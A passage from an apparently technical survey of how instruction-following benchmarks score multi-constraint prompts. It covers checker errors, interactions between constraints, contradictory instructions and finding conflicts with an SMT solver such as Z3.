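| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 1 | 64.2% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% | 3 | 24.1% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.4% | 5 | 17.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 6 | 12.4% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 11 | 39.4% | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 11th to third is partly an artifact of missing tags. The models were supposed to put their final answer between tags, but Gemini did so only 47% of the time. Without tags, the checkers read the whole response, including any reasoning, and many constraints failed together. This lowered its average score without affecting the outputs that had passed every constraint. Some of the differences between the two columns also come from weighting, because the pooled average gives an output with 12 constraints 12 times the weight of an output with one, while the strict score counts each output once.

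The limit on output length also affected the results. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) to 16,384. The other models kept the lower limit, so their scores may understate the ability of those that reason at length.

Other benchmarks show the same decline in strict scores. In *ComplexIF*, the average share of models that solved a task fell from 33.5% with one constraint to 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. *SWE-IF* (2025), which tests programming, found that most advanced models scored below 50 when they had to satisfy three or more instructions together. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a simple statistical model predicted performance from the number of instructions alone, with an error of about 10%.

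A strict score therefore means little without the number of constraints per prompt. The same model will score much lower on a benchmark with six constraints than on one with two. Vasileva also reports the smallest number of constraints at which a model's strict score drops below 50%. That number was seven for GPT-5.5 and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

The strict score is also uninformative when a benchmark's instructions contradict each other, since every output then scores 0. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random without removing impossible combinations. The average score fell from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with 20, depending on the model. These figures reflect both the models' failures and combinations that no model could have satisfied.

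### Partial credit for a single constraint

Both scores use pass-or-fail verdicts, which treat a near miss as a complete failure. An answer of 48 words fails a constraint that requires exactly 50, just as an answer of 500 words does. Vasileva's checkers therefore also return a partial score between 0 and 1, which is about 0.96 for the 48-word answer. For a constraint that forbids repeating any word, the models' mean partial score was 78.6%, but they fully satisfied the constraint only 28.4% of the time.

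For semantic constraints, Lee and colleagues use the labels "yes", "partial" and "no". ComplexBench has no middle label, and its judge must answer "no" even if a response is mostly correct. Its scores are therefore averages of fairly strict verdicts.

Partial credit helps with diagnosis because it distinguishes a model that nearly follows a constraint from one that ignores it. However, it can be a misleading measure of success. If an essay must avoid the letter "e" but uses it in two words, its partial score may be close to 1 even though it breaks the rule.

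### How checker errors add up

So far we have mostly assumed that the verdicts are correct. When some are wrong, strict scoring magnifies one kind of error. The rates below are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose each checker wrongly rejects 3% of the outputs that satisfy its constraint, and the checkers err independently. An output that follows all eight constraints gets a strict score of 1 only if all eight checkers are right. The probability of this is:

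0.97⁸ ≈ 0.784

Strict scoring would therefore reject about 22% of fully compliant outputs with eight constraints, compared with about 9% with three and about 31% with 12. A perfect model would appear to get worse as instructions grew longer, with its strict score falling from 97% for one constraint to 78% for eight, even though its average score would stay at 97%.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on reliability, proves general bounds for a process that succeeds only if every stage does, without assuming that the stages fail independently. For these eight checkers, the false rejection rate is between 3%, if they all err on the same outputs, and 24%, if their errors never overlap. Independent errors give a rate close to the upper bound.

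A false acceptance, by contrast, happens only when the checkers miss every violation in an output. Suppose each checker misses 10% of violations, independently of the others. An output with one violation then has at most a 10% chance of passing, and an output with two has at most a 1% chance. Adding constraints does not make a single violation easier to catch. False acceptances are mostly outputs with one violation, and their number depends on the checker for the broken constraint.

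Strict scoring therefore tends to underestimate a good model when instructions are long. Checker errors of this size can't explain a strict score as low as 5.7%, but they could easily account for a ten-point gap between a benchmark with three constraints per prompt and one with eight.

Real error rates vary widely between checkers. Anand and Chattaraj changed 8.0% of their verdicts after a pilot audit. People then reviewed about 500 verdicts from 19 of the checkers, and agreed with 18 of them every time and with the remaining one 80% of the time. Under strict scoring, a single weak checker like this can badly distort the score, because an output can't pass overall more often than it passes its least reliable check.

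Vasileva audited an earlier version of the benchmark with 30 constraint types and found problems with 5,733 of 55,962 reported failures, or 10.2%. About two thirds of these came from notes that models had added to their answers. A model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then add, "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'", which breaks the rule. Some people would call this a real violation, since the constraint applied to the whole response. The answer tags were meant to separate the essay from such notes.

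A later audit of the full benchmark found that the function for locating those tags sometimes picked the wrong pair, which affected at least 7,581 verdicts across all constraint types. Checkers that share code can fail together. Vasileva corrected this fault and two others before calculating the final scores, but left a fourth, in which the checker for a constraint on item order cannot read some list formats. In a sample of responses that had narrowly failed this constraint, about 27% had the order right. In a prompt with eight constraints, such an error lowers the average score by one eighth but changes a strict score from 1 to 0.

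## Interactions that separate checkers miss

A checker that is always correct when its constraint appears alone can still fail when a second constraint is added. Testing checkers on one constraint at a time, as AutoIF does, cannot reveal these errors. The checker may read the wrong part of the output or misread text added to satisfy another constraint. A condition may never be met, and whether a later step is correct may depend on an earlier one.

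### Scope

Suppose an instruction requires a notice about a library's new hours, with a title, in at most 50 words not counting the title. One checker tests for a title, and the other counts the words in the whole response. Each works well when its constraint appears alone. A notice with a six-word title and a 48-word body follows the instruction, but the word counter counts 54 words and rejects it. If the instruction instead required at least 50 words, the counter would wrongly accept a 46-word body, because the title brings the total to 52.

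A constraint's scope is the part of the output it applies to. The word limit's scope, for example, excludes the title. Many instructions don't state their scope. Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of their 22 code-checkable constraints. One pair required exactly five bullets and a section headed "Assumptions" with at least two items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied each constraint every time on its own, but never both together, probably because it wrote five bullets of advice and then listed its assumptions as further bullets, which the counter added to the total. Anand and Chattaraj class this as a failure by the model, though a user who wanted five pieces of advice might disagree.

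Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, make scope an explicit part of every constraint. Their scheme describes a constraint by its scope, target and range. The scope selects segments of the output, the target is what to measure in each segment, and the range gives the lowest and highest values allowed. For the library notice, the scope is everything below the title, the target is the number of words, and the range is 0 to 50. A constraint holds if

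lⱼ ≤ aⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every selected segment j,

where aⱼ is the measured value and lⱼ and uⱼ are its limits. The scope can be the whole output, every unit of one kind (such as each paragraph), a position, or the units that meet a condition, such as sentences containing "however". Scopes can also nest, as in "the final sentence of every paragraph".

The same work has some of the best evidence on how well generated checkers handle instructions with several constraints. Annotators judged 5,350 constraints in responses to 500 instructions. The responses violated about a third of them, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the annotators 66% of the time. Three models then checked the same constraints in four ways:

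| Model | Code reads whole response | Judge alone | Judge with code written in advance | Judge with code fitted to the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.9% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.1% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 93.5% |

The first method, the usual one, agreed least with the annotators for all three models. In the last method, the judge reads the response before writing code, then uses the program's results to reach a verdict. For "10 titles, each containing 8 words", it can look at how the response marks its titles and write code that extracts them. Most of the improvement over plain code remained when the judge wrote its code without seeing the response, so having a judge interpret the results seems to matter more than tailoring the program to the response.

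These results look worse for code than those of Peng and colleagues, who found code much better than a judge on constraints that code can check. Part of the difference comes from the measure. When Wen, Niu and colleagues compared which of two responses satisfied more constraints, in a test similar to Peng and colleagues', code beat the two weaker judges and lost only to the strongest. The table also includes constraints on the whole response and counts errors of every kind, so scope alone may not explain the gap.

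### One constraint changes what another checker reads

Take the instruction "Rank a mouse, a rabbit and a horse by size in a numbered list, and include exactly two whole numbers that add up to 50." A model answers:

1. Mouse, about 10 cm
2. Rabbit, about 40 cm
3. Horse

A reader would count two numbers, 10 and 40. The number checker also counts the list markers 1, 2 and 3, so it finds five numbers that add up to 56 and rejects the answer. The number checker would be correct for any answer without a numbered list, and the list checker is correct here.

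Vasileva's benchmark avoids this collision by never pairing a required numbered list with either of two constraints that count numbers. An earlier version allowed a numbered list together with a ban on digits. Some models tried to satisfy both by writing "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit". These answers were in the right order and used no digits, but the list checker required a digit before each item, so it detected no list. Vasileva counted 126 of these false rejections, and the final version blocks the pair.

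Another collision involves JSON, a format that stores text in labelled fields. An instruction might ask for a JSON object and nothing else, with a film described in exactly three sentences. Vasileva's rules don't combine JSON-only answers with nine constraints whose checkers split text into sentences, on the grounds that these checkers would find no sentences and always fail. Yet a "description" field can hold three sentences, so the constraints are compatible under an ordinary reading. The problem lies in how the sentence-based checker finds sentences.

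How the code handles an empty list determines whether the error is a false acceptance or a false rejection. A checker that requires exactly three sentences will reject an answer in which it finds none. One that requires every sentence to have at least five words may accept the same answer, because Python's `all` function returns True for an empty list.

Some collisions between constraints cause checkers to accept bad answers. Anand and Chattaraj had one constraint that required the whole response to be wrapped in a code fence (a line of three backticks before and after the text) and another that required a title of at most ten words on the first line. Their title checker treated the opening fence as the title, so it could pass a response with a title of any length. They found this error in an audit and corrected the affected scores.

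The same title checker shows how a collision can look like a weakness in the model. When asked for either one alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always produced valid JSON or a short enough title, but it failed every time when asked for both. In an example from GPT-5-mini, the whole JSON object was on one line, and the checker treated its 29 words as the title. A checker that only counts words on the first line would presumably have accepted an opening brace on its own line as a title, so the verdict depends on where the line breaks fall.

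Vasileva's audits found that, in the earlier version of the benchmark, code blocks caused 503 false rejections by checkers that count units such as sentences, lines or words. Numbered lists caused another 379, because the sentence splitter breaks after a full stop and a space, and so treats "1." as a sentence. Including those from digit-free lists, the errors total 1,008, or 1.8% of all reported failures. In some cases, the model may have chosen to write a list or code block when no constraint required one. The percentage also excludes pairs that the benchmark had already blocked.

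The rate was much higher among near misses. On the full benchmark, Vasileva sampled responses that had almost satisfied a constraint on the order or length of sentences, and found that 33% to 59% of the recorded failures were wrong. The sentence splitter had treated JSON, tables and bullet points as prose. When an answer contained more than one JSON object, the checker for a logic puzzle treated everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace as a single object, which caused 1,051 false rejections. This fault lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzles from 59% to 15%. Vasileva corrected both faults, and a third, before the final scoring.

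### Conditions

"Describe the planets in a table. If there is a table, it must have three columns." The first checker looks for a table. The second might be written like this, with `find_tables` standing for a function that returns each table in the response:

```python
def three_columns(response):
    tables = find_tables(response)
    return all(t.columns == 3 for t in tables)
```

If the model writes a paragraph instead, `find_tables` returns an empty list and the second checker passes. This is a vacuous truth, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The pass is reasonable when tables are optional. Here the table is required, yet an answer without one gets an average score of 1/2, the same as a table with two columns. Dependency aggregation would remove the undeserved half if someone had recorded that the column rule depends on the table.

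The strict score is correctly 0, but only because another checker tests for the table, and that checker may not exist. When Peng and colleagues prompt a model to list constraints, they tell it not to generate checkers for the task itself. If the model treats "Describe the planets in a table" as the task, only the column checker remains, and a paragraph passes the whole instruction.

Even with an explicit scope, a constraint passes under the rule in *ScopeIF* when the scope selects nothing, because the rule only requires every selected segment to fall within the constraint's limits. For example, a constraint on "sentences containing 'however'" passes if the response never uses the word.

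One solution is to add a third verdict for rules that don't apply. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents obey rules placed in system prompts, project files and other sources. Its evaluator marks each rule as pass, fail or not applicable, and scores only the rules that apply. This makes a large difference when there are many rules. Each task contains 25 to 35 rules, of which only 10 to 27 can be scored. Suppose a task has 30 rules, 18 of them apply, and the agent follows 12 of those 18. Its score is 12/18, or 67%. If the 12 rules that don't apply passed automatically, the score would be 24/30, or 80%.

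In the planets example, however, a checker that looked only at the output would also be wrong to return "not applicable", because the model would have removed a rule from its score by failing to write the table. The checker has to use the whole instruction to determine whether the condition was allowed to be false or the model made it false by breaking another constraint.

### Sequence

"List five fruits. Then list the same fruits in alphabetical order." One checker tests whether the first list has five items, and another whether the second list is alphabetical. A model writes "pear, fig, apple, plum, kiwi" and then "apple, banana, cherry, grape, lemon". Both checkers pass, although the second list contains mostly different fruits. The correct test compares the two lists:

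```python
second == sorted(first)
```

A test that covers both steps is no harder to write than the separate tests, but it needs the model's output from the first step as input. The expected answer for the second step depends on that output, so nobody can store it with the instruction in advance.

The comparison also helps when the first step is wrong. If the model lists only four fruits and then sorts those four correctly, the response fails the first check but passes the comparison, which shows that the mistake was in the listing step. Requiring five items in both lists would count that mistake twice.

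In tasks where a model uses tools, the order of actions can matter even if the final result looks right. One task in *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to call a tool that identifies philosophers before one that looks up historical figures. Two checkers that each search for one of these calls would accept them in the wrong order. *CCTU*'s checkers read the record of the interaction so far after every step. They immediately reject a call that comes too early and return a message telling the agent which tool it should have used first.

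*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has a planning model write a check for each step of its plan. These checks usually produced fewer false acceptances than more general checks, but sometimes produced more false rejections, particularly on two programming benchmarks. The stricter checks may reject some correct intermediate results because the planner can only guess what form those results will take.

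There is less evidence on conditions and sequences than on the other two mechanisms. Vasileva's benchmark and the stacks of Anand and Chattaraj join constraints only with And, so their audits could hardly have found errors involving conditions or sequences.

### Accumulation or interference

The interactions described so far are between checkers. Constraints might also interfere with each other in the model that writes the answer, if trying to satisfy one makes the model worse at satisfying another. Vasileva looked for this by measuring which constraints fail together.

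For two constraints A and B, take only the prompts that contain both. Let p(A) and p(B) be their pass rates there, and p(AB) the share of outputs that pass both. The correlation between the two verdicts is

φ = (p(AB) − p(A)p(B)) / √(p(A)(1 − p(A)) p(B)(1 − p(B))).

The φ coefficient between two checkers' verdicts is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if they are always the same. If half of outputs pass each constraint, 25% pass both when the verdicts are independent and 37.5% when φ is 0.5.

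Vasileva calculated φ for 601 of the 630 possible pairs, separately for each model. The calculation held the number of constraints fixed, because otherwise all constraints would seem to fail together in the longest prompts. The mean φ was only +0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. In the example above, a φ of 0.067 would raise the share of outputs that pass both from 25% to 26.7%.

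The highest correlations were around 0.5. The highest of all involved two document formats (φ = 0.517). Another pair combined an exact number of sentences with an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word (0.501), and a third combined a required sum of integers with a required count of distinct numbers (0.490). In each pair, both checkers read the same feature of the output. For example, a model that writes six sentences instead of five fails both the sentence count and a five-letter acrostic. Across the benchmark, pairs that shared a feature had a mean absolute correlation of 0.113, compared with 0.058 for the others.

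Vasileva concludes that models fail long instructions because the chances of failing each constraint accumulate, not because the constraints interfere with each other. If so, choosing constraints that go well together would hardly help, and models would have to become more reliable on each constraint.

This is good evidence about the models, at least for constraints joined by And, but it doesn't show that checkers are free of interactions. Before prompting any model, Vasileva removed known collisions, including the numbered list with its countable markers and the JSON answer without sentences, so the low average covers only the combinations that remained. The screening program rejected about 32% of combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of 12. Many of the rejected combinations were real contradictions or impossible sums, but others were collisions between checkers.

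The measure can also miss a collision. Suppose a number checker passes 90% of answers normally but only 30% when the prompt also requires a numbered list. If its verdict doesn't depend on whether the list is correct, φ is still 0, because the collision lowers p(B) in every prompt used in the calculation and leaves no unaffected prompts for comparison. If the checker rejects every such answer, φ is undefined.

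Anand and Chattaraj measured interactions between constraints by subtracting the product of the pass rates for each constraint alone from the rate at which both passed together. After excluding 15 impossible pairs, they found that about 12% of the rest failed together significantly more often than expected. They attribute the decline in performance to interference, which seems to contradict Vasileva. But they didn't screen their combinations, and some of their strongest conflicts, such as JSON with a short title, could come from the checkers. They also found the fewest conflicting pairs in GPT-5-mini, the model whose performance fell most, and attributed its decline to accumulation.

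Even high values of φ are ambiguous. When a sentence count and an acrostic fail together, the model may have written the wrong number of sentences, or the shared splitter may have miscounted them. Vasileva's repair removes tables, lists and JSON before splitting, but it covered six other checkers, so part of the correlation between these two could still come from the code.

### How often checkers need correction

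Few studies have measured errors in generated checkers when several constraints apply. In *CCTU*, which has 200 tasks with an average of seven types of constraint each, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the checking code. Graduate students then reviewed it until two in a row found no fault. They revised the code for 54 tasks, or 27%, and 35 of these needed a second round of corrections. If each task had seven checkers and the faults were independent, between 4% and 5% of checkers would have been faulty.

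One of the faults was that a checker for JSON format also tested the number of words, which another checker already did. An answer in perfect JSON that was too long therefore failed both. The strict score would be the same, but the average score would count one mistake as two failed constraints. Each function looks sensible by itself, and the duplication is noticeable only when someone reads them together.

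As with checkers for mathematical answers, most known errors are false rejections. In *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, a person reviewed 100 automatic verdicts and found that eight of the 47 failures, about one in six, should have been passes. The reviewer agreed with all 53 passes, but a sample this small could easily miss an error rate of a few percent. Collisions that cause wrong passes, such as the code fence taken for a title or a condition that never applies, may also be hard to notice because nobody has a reason to question a pass.

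### Repairs

One fix is to parse the response once, before any checker runs. A single program can separate the title, paragraphs, list items, tables and code, and pass each checker only the parts it needs. The number checker then receives "Mouse, about 10 cm" without the "1." in front of it. Vasileva's function for removing tables and lists before splitting sentences does part of this.

However, one fault in the shared program can affect every verdict, as happened with Vasileva's answer tags. Small choices in such a program can also have large effects. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which two configurations of the same library for comparing mathematical answers disagreed on 49.9% of a set of equivalent rewrites.

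Another fix is to state a constraint's scope when creating its checker. The prompt by Peng and colleagues requires this and gives the example of a 300-word limit that could apply to the whole text or to one section. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for agents, first extracts the relevant passage, as ComplexBench does, but has a model write both the extraction instruction and the checking code.

Both methods add a step that can fail. Su and colleagues traced all 23 false acceptances by their verifier to a model that changed the output while passing it to a checker, which removed the violation. This would be avoided if the model returned line numbers and a program copied the lines. Scope arguments can also be wrong. Dong, Zhang and colleagues found that some IFEval prompts directly contradicted the arguments given to the checkers, even though those arguments were only simple numbers and keywords.

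The most direct fix is to test the checkers together. For an instruction with eight constraints, a person or a model could write one response that satisfies all eight and eight more that each break exactly one. The first response should pass every checker, and each of the others should fail only the checker for the constraint it breaks. A numbered list with two other numbers in it would expose the counting error, as would a long title inside a code fence.

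The nine responses still have to be correct, and a model that misunderstands the instruction may repeat its mistake in both the checkers and the examples. A response also can't always break just one constraint. Removing a table, for example, also removes its columns. The test then at least requires deciding what the second verdict should be.

ComplexIF drops any task that a strong model can't solve, so it already removes tasks with two checkers that no answer can pass together. This filter can't catch false acceptances, however, because they make a task easier to pass.

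*Veritas* (2026) shows how to look for both kinds of error in checkers for agent tasks. A model reads a checker's code, lists the points at which its verdict changes, and writes solutions that fall on either side of each point. A suspected fault counts only if the real checker gives the wrong verdict when run on one of these solutions. In one benchmark, this method confirmed that the official checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. The same approach would suit text constraints, using responses that test how two constraints interact, such as a 50-word notice with a title above it.

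## Contradictory constraints and how they are found

A user asks a model to email a software developer and request a product demo. The instruction requires the email to contain exactly five sentences, but later requires at least ten. No email can satisfy both constraints, so the instruction is contradictory. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a benchmark that tests how models respond when users contradict themselves, as people easily do in a long request.

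Checkers for these two constraints could judge every email correctly, and the resulting score would still be of little use.

### What the scores do with a contradiction

Here are the scores for three possible emails, looking only at the two length constraints:

| Email | Exactly five sentences | At least ten sentences | Strict score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences | pass | fail | 0 | 1/2 |
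| 7 sentences | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |
| 12 sentences | fail | pass | 0 | 1/2 |

The strict score is always 0, so if 5% of a benchmark's instructions are contradictory, even a perfect model can't score more than 95%.

The average score rewards the model for satisfying either one of two contradictory constraints. It also hides the conflict, because if two of an instruction's eight constraints contradict each other, the best possible average is 7/8, the same score a response would get for failing one constraint by mistake.

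Neither score increases when a reply points out the problem. The full instruction contains a second conflict, because the email must begin with "I hope this message finds you well" but also start with an apology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named both conflicts and asked the user which version to write. This is probably the most helpful reply, but it contains no email, so it fails nearly every constraint. It might pass the sentence-count check, because it happens to be five sentences long. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the conflicts, and would get a much higher average.

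An answer can sometimes pass the checks for two contradictory constraints. This might happen if one checker counts sentences by their full stops and the other by line breaks. In an email with five sentences on separate lines, plus a subject line, a greeting and a five-line signature, the first checker would count five sentences and the second twelve. Loose checking can have the same effect. If an answer must have at most 50 words and also more than 50, a model might write "Sure, here it is:" above a 48-word text. A program that applies IFEval's loose rule to each constraint separately passes both, because the full answer has 52 words and the version without its first line has 48.

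A double pass can also mean that the constraints were compatible. He et al. treat the two opening constraints as contradictory, but an email could open with "I hope this message finds you well, and I apologize for the short notice." A judge who takes "start" to mean the first sentence could reasonably accept this as meeting both constraints.

### Prompts that no output can satisfy

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, normally excludes contradictory combinations of constraints but includes some on purpose. One of these prompts forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". None of the 15 models produced an output that passed every constraint in any of these impossible prompts.

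The paper gives two figures for the number of prompts, 444 in the main text and 57 in an appendix on the models. The appendix on the experiment describes 19 types of contradiction with three topics each, which makes 57 prompts. It also analyzes 389 prompts in which a larger set of constraints can't all hold. Together these come to 446, close to the main text's figure. The number of verdicts also fits the larger figure. With 15 models, 55,645 verdicts come to about eight constraints per prompt if there were 444 prompts, but about 65 if there were 57, and the benchmark never uses more than 12.

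Vasileva most likely designed 57 impossible prompts and later found nearly 390 more among the 4,470 ordinary ones. If so, the program meant to keep contradictions out missed them in almost 9% of the ordinary prompts. The impossible prompts are not part of the benchmark's main scores.

Vasileva concludes from the lack of passes that the checkers are airtight. The larger prompts are weak evidence for this, because few outputs pass that many constraints even when the constraints are compatible. The designed prompts are a better test. However, an audit of passing responses found six that satisfied a supposedly contradictory pair. One constraint required each sentence to be longer than the last, and the other required short and long sentences to alternate. A short sentence followed by a long one satisfies both. These six cases are hard to reconcile with the reported zero passes, unless the prompts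 contained another constraint that the responses failed.

When two constraints directly contradicted each other, models tended to keep the same one:

| Constraint kept | Pass rate | Constraint given up | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include integers with a given sum | 0% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | Steadily lengthen or shorten sentences | 7% |

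Vasileva reports that this order held for all 15 models. Adding two to six compatible constraints to the prompt did not change which constraint models followed in the first row. The pattern seems real, but it may not reflect how models prioritize constraints. When given only one constraint, models included the required words 98% of the time but avoided a letter only 47% of the time. A model that follows whichever constraint is easier would produce the same result, since writing "telephone" already breaks the ban on "e".

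The result in the second row may be partly due to the checker. The constraint against digits requires models to write numbers as words. A response containing "ten" and "forty" arguably includes two integers that add up to 50, but the checker detects only digits. This can't be the whole explanation, because another constraint that explicitly required numbers written as digits also had a pass rate of 0%.

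One of the designed prompts forbids the letter "r" and asks for a ranking of animals such as a rabbit, a raven and a rooster. The ranking passed in 33% of responses and the letter ban in 7%. Vasileva suggests that models prioritize the constraint that took more planning, but notes that there were only three such prompts. Since both constraints can't pass together, about 60% of the responses must have failed both, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

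In the 389 larger prompts, models mostly met the constraints that are easy in any prompt, such as avoiding a particular word (met 90–100% of the time), and failed the hard ones, such as writing an exact number of characters (met 0–7% of the time). They usually fail the hard ones in satisfiable prompts too.

In 989 of the 5,267 recorded failures of the letter ban, the response declared the task infeasible and used the forbidden letter in its explanation. GPT-5.2 produced 443 of these responses. An evaluator has to know whether a task is actually impossible before giving credit for such a response, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed.

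### Whether models notice

ConInstruct tests the detection of contradictory constraints using instructions whose conflicts are known. He et al. wrote 100 seed instructions for tasks such as emails, travel plans and reviews. GPT-4o expanded each one with six types of constraints: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. The demo email originally had one conflict-free set of constraints, which included the requirements for five sentences and the opening phrase.

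For each expanded instruction, GPT-4o also wrote new constraints that contradict existing ones. Of the nine types of conflict, six are between constraints of the same type, such as a formal and an informal tone. The other three are between a phrase constraint and a keyword, content, or style constraint. For example, an email can't open with "I hope this message finds you well" if its first sentence must avoid the word "message".

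Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised ambiguous cases, such as an email that must be "brief" but also 150 to 200 words long. Each of the 864 resulting instructions has one conflict, added to the end of the original instruction.

In the detection test, models answered yes or no to whether each instruction contained conflicting constraints. The test mixed the conflicting instructions with the 100 conflict-free ones. He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged instructions that contain a conflict) and recall (the share of conflicting instructions that the model flags).

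| Model | Same type | Different types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.7% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 74.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.3% | 64.8% | 67.1% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. He et al. compare them with random guessing, which scores about 49%, but always answering yes would average about 66%, which Gemini 1.5 Flash barely beat.

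An F1 score can also hide false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores on each conflict type imply that it caught every conflict in five of the nine types but also flagged 26 of the 100 conflict-free instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged only nine of those, but missed 53 of the 100 conflicts between a keyword and a phrase. The newer model's better score across types therefore came with many more false alarms, unless some of them were real conflicts that the annotators missed.

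Models that can detect a conflict when asked often don't mention it otherwise. In a second test, six models responded to the instructions without being asked about conflicts. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, the best detector, in 96%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged conflicts in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and in the other 9% stating how it had resolved the conflict and then answering. With five or six conflicts, it asked for clarification 83% of the time.

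When a prompt told models to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked about 96 of 100 instructions with one conflict and 40 of 100 with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about 82 of the instructions with a conflict and 28 of those without.

When models did not mention a conflict, the order of the constraints affected which one they followed. GPT-4o satisfied 87% of the original constraints when nothing contradicted them. This fell to 65% when the contradicting constraint came before the original and to 44% when it came after.

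The newest model in these tests is from September 2025, so current models may do better. The conflicts are also fairly easy to find, because He et al. left out those that require several steps of reasoning, and a reader can compare the two sides of each conflict directly.

### Rejecting combinations in advance

Vasileva's benchmark builds prompts from a fixed list of constraint types, so a program can look for conflicts without using a model. The program applies three kinds of rules.

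The simplest is a table of pairs that must never appear together. There are nine of these. One separates a numbered list from a bullet list whose instructions forbid numbered lists. Another 12 rules keep JSON-only answers apart from other constraints, including the nine that depend on sentences. (The final list of 36 types no longer includes a JSON-only answer of this kind, so these 12 rules seem to come from an earlier version.)

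Some of the blocked pairs are not contradictions. Besides the collisions between checkers described earlier, the table blocks the pair that requires a response to state its own word count and to use every word only once. The stated reason is that the required phrase repeats common words, but "This text contains exactly 6 words." has six different words and gives the right count. Blocking a compatible pair does a benchmark very little harm, while missing a contradiction makes a prompt impossible to satisfy, so it makes sense to block too many pairs rather than too few.

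Another 14 checks depend on the parameters, which are the numbers and words that fill the blanks in a constraint. For example, a response can include the word "solar" without using the letter "e", but not without using the letter "o". A response of exactly 50 words can have a word count divisible by 5, but not by 7.

Some of these checks require working out what a constraint implies. If the first letters of a text's sentences must spell DREAM, the text must have exactly five sentences. If the same text must have three paragraphs with at least two sentences each, it needs at least six. The program can compare the two counts and reject the combination. This is called propagation, because information from one constraint passes to another.

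Propagation matters most when a conflict involves more than two constraints. Suppose a response must have exactly 50 words, exactly six sentences, and at least ten words in each sentence. Any two of these constraints are compatible:

- Fifty words fit into six sentences, for example five of eight words and one of ten.
- Fifty words can form sentences of at least ten words if there are five of them.
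- Six sentences of at least ten words are possible in a response of 60 words.

All three together are impossible, because six sentences of ten words already make 60. Even a complete table of pairs would miss this conflict, as would a model that compares the constraints two at a time. Vasileva's program multiplies the number of sentences by the minimum length and rejects the prompt if the product exceeds the word count.

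ConInstruct contains a similar conflict but presents it as a pair of constraints. The first requires exactly five paragraphs of at least 80 words each, and the second allows at most 300 words in total. The first is really two constraints, and removing either one resolves the conflict.

A rough calculation explains most of the rise in rejected combinations as prompts get longer. Four constraints form six pairs, and 12 constraints form 66. If about 6.2% of pairs clashed, independently of each other, the rejection rates would be those in the last column:

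| Constraints | Pairs | Combinations rejected | Expected from pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

The 6.2% is chosen to match the first row, but it also fits the other rows almost exactly. Anand and Chattaraj excluded a similar share of their constraint pairs as impossible, 15 of 231, or 6.5%. At these rates, almost every prompt that combines a dozen such constraints at random should contain a conflict. The close fit doesn't show that conflicts among three or more constraints are rare, because the program has few rules for finding them. This may be why it missed so many impossible prompts.

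### Proving a contradiction with a solver

Writing a separate rule for every possible conflict soon becomes impractical. A more general method is to translate the constraints into formulas and give them to a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any values make all the formulas true. SMT solvers (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") can also handle arithmetic. With the solver Z3, the three-way conflict takes a few lines of Python:

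```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver

words, sentences = Ints("words sentences")
s = Solver()
s.assert_and_track(words == 50, "word_count")
s.assert_and_track(sentences == 6, "sentence_count")
s.assert_and_track(words >= 10 * sentences, "sentence_length")
print(s.check())
print(s.unsat_core())
```

The first `print` outputs `unsat`, meaning that no values satisfy all the constraints. The second outputs the names of all three constraints, which form an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own. If the instruction also required a title and banned commas, those two constraints would not have to appear in the core, so a user could see which constraints conflict.

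A core may include constraints that aren't needed for the contradiction. A program can shrink it by leaving out one constraint at a time and running the solver again. If the remaining constraints are still contradictory, the one left out can be removed. Here, leaving out any of the three makes the other two satisfiable, so all three must stay. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses cores of this kind to find which of a model's successive answers contradict each other.

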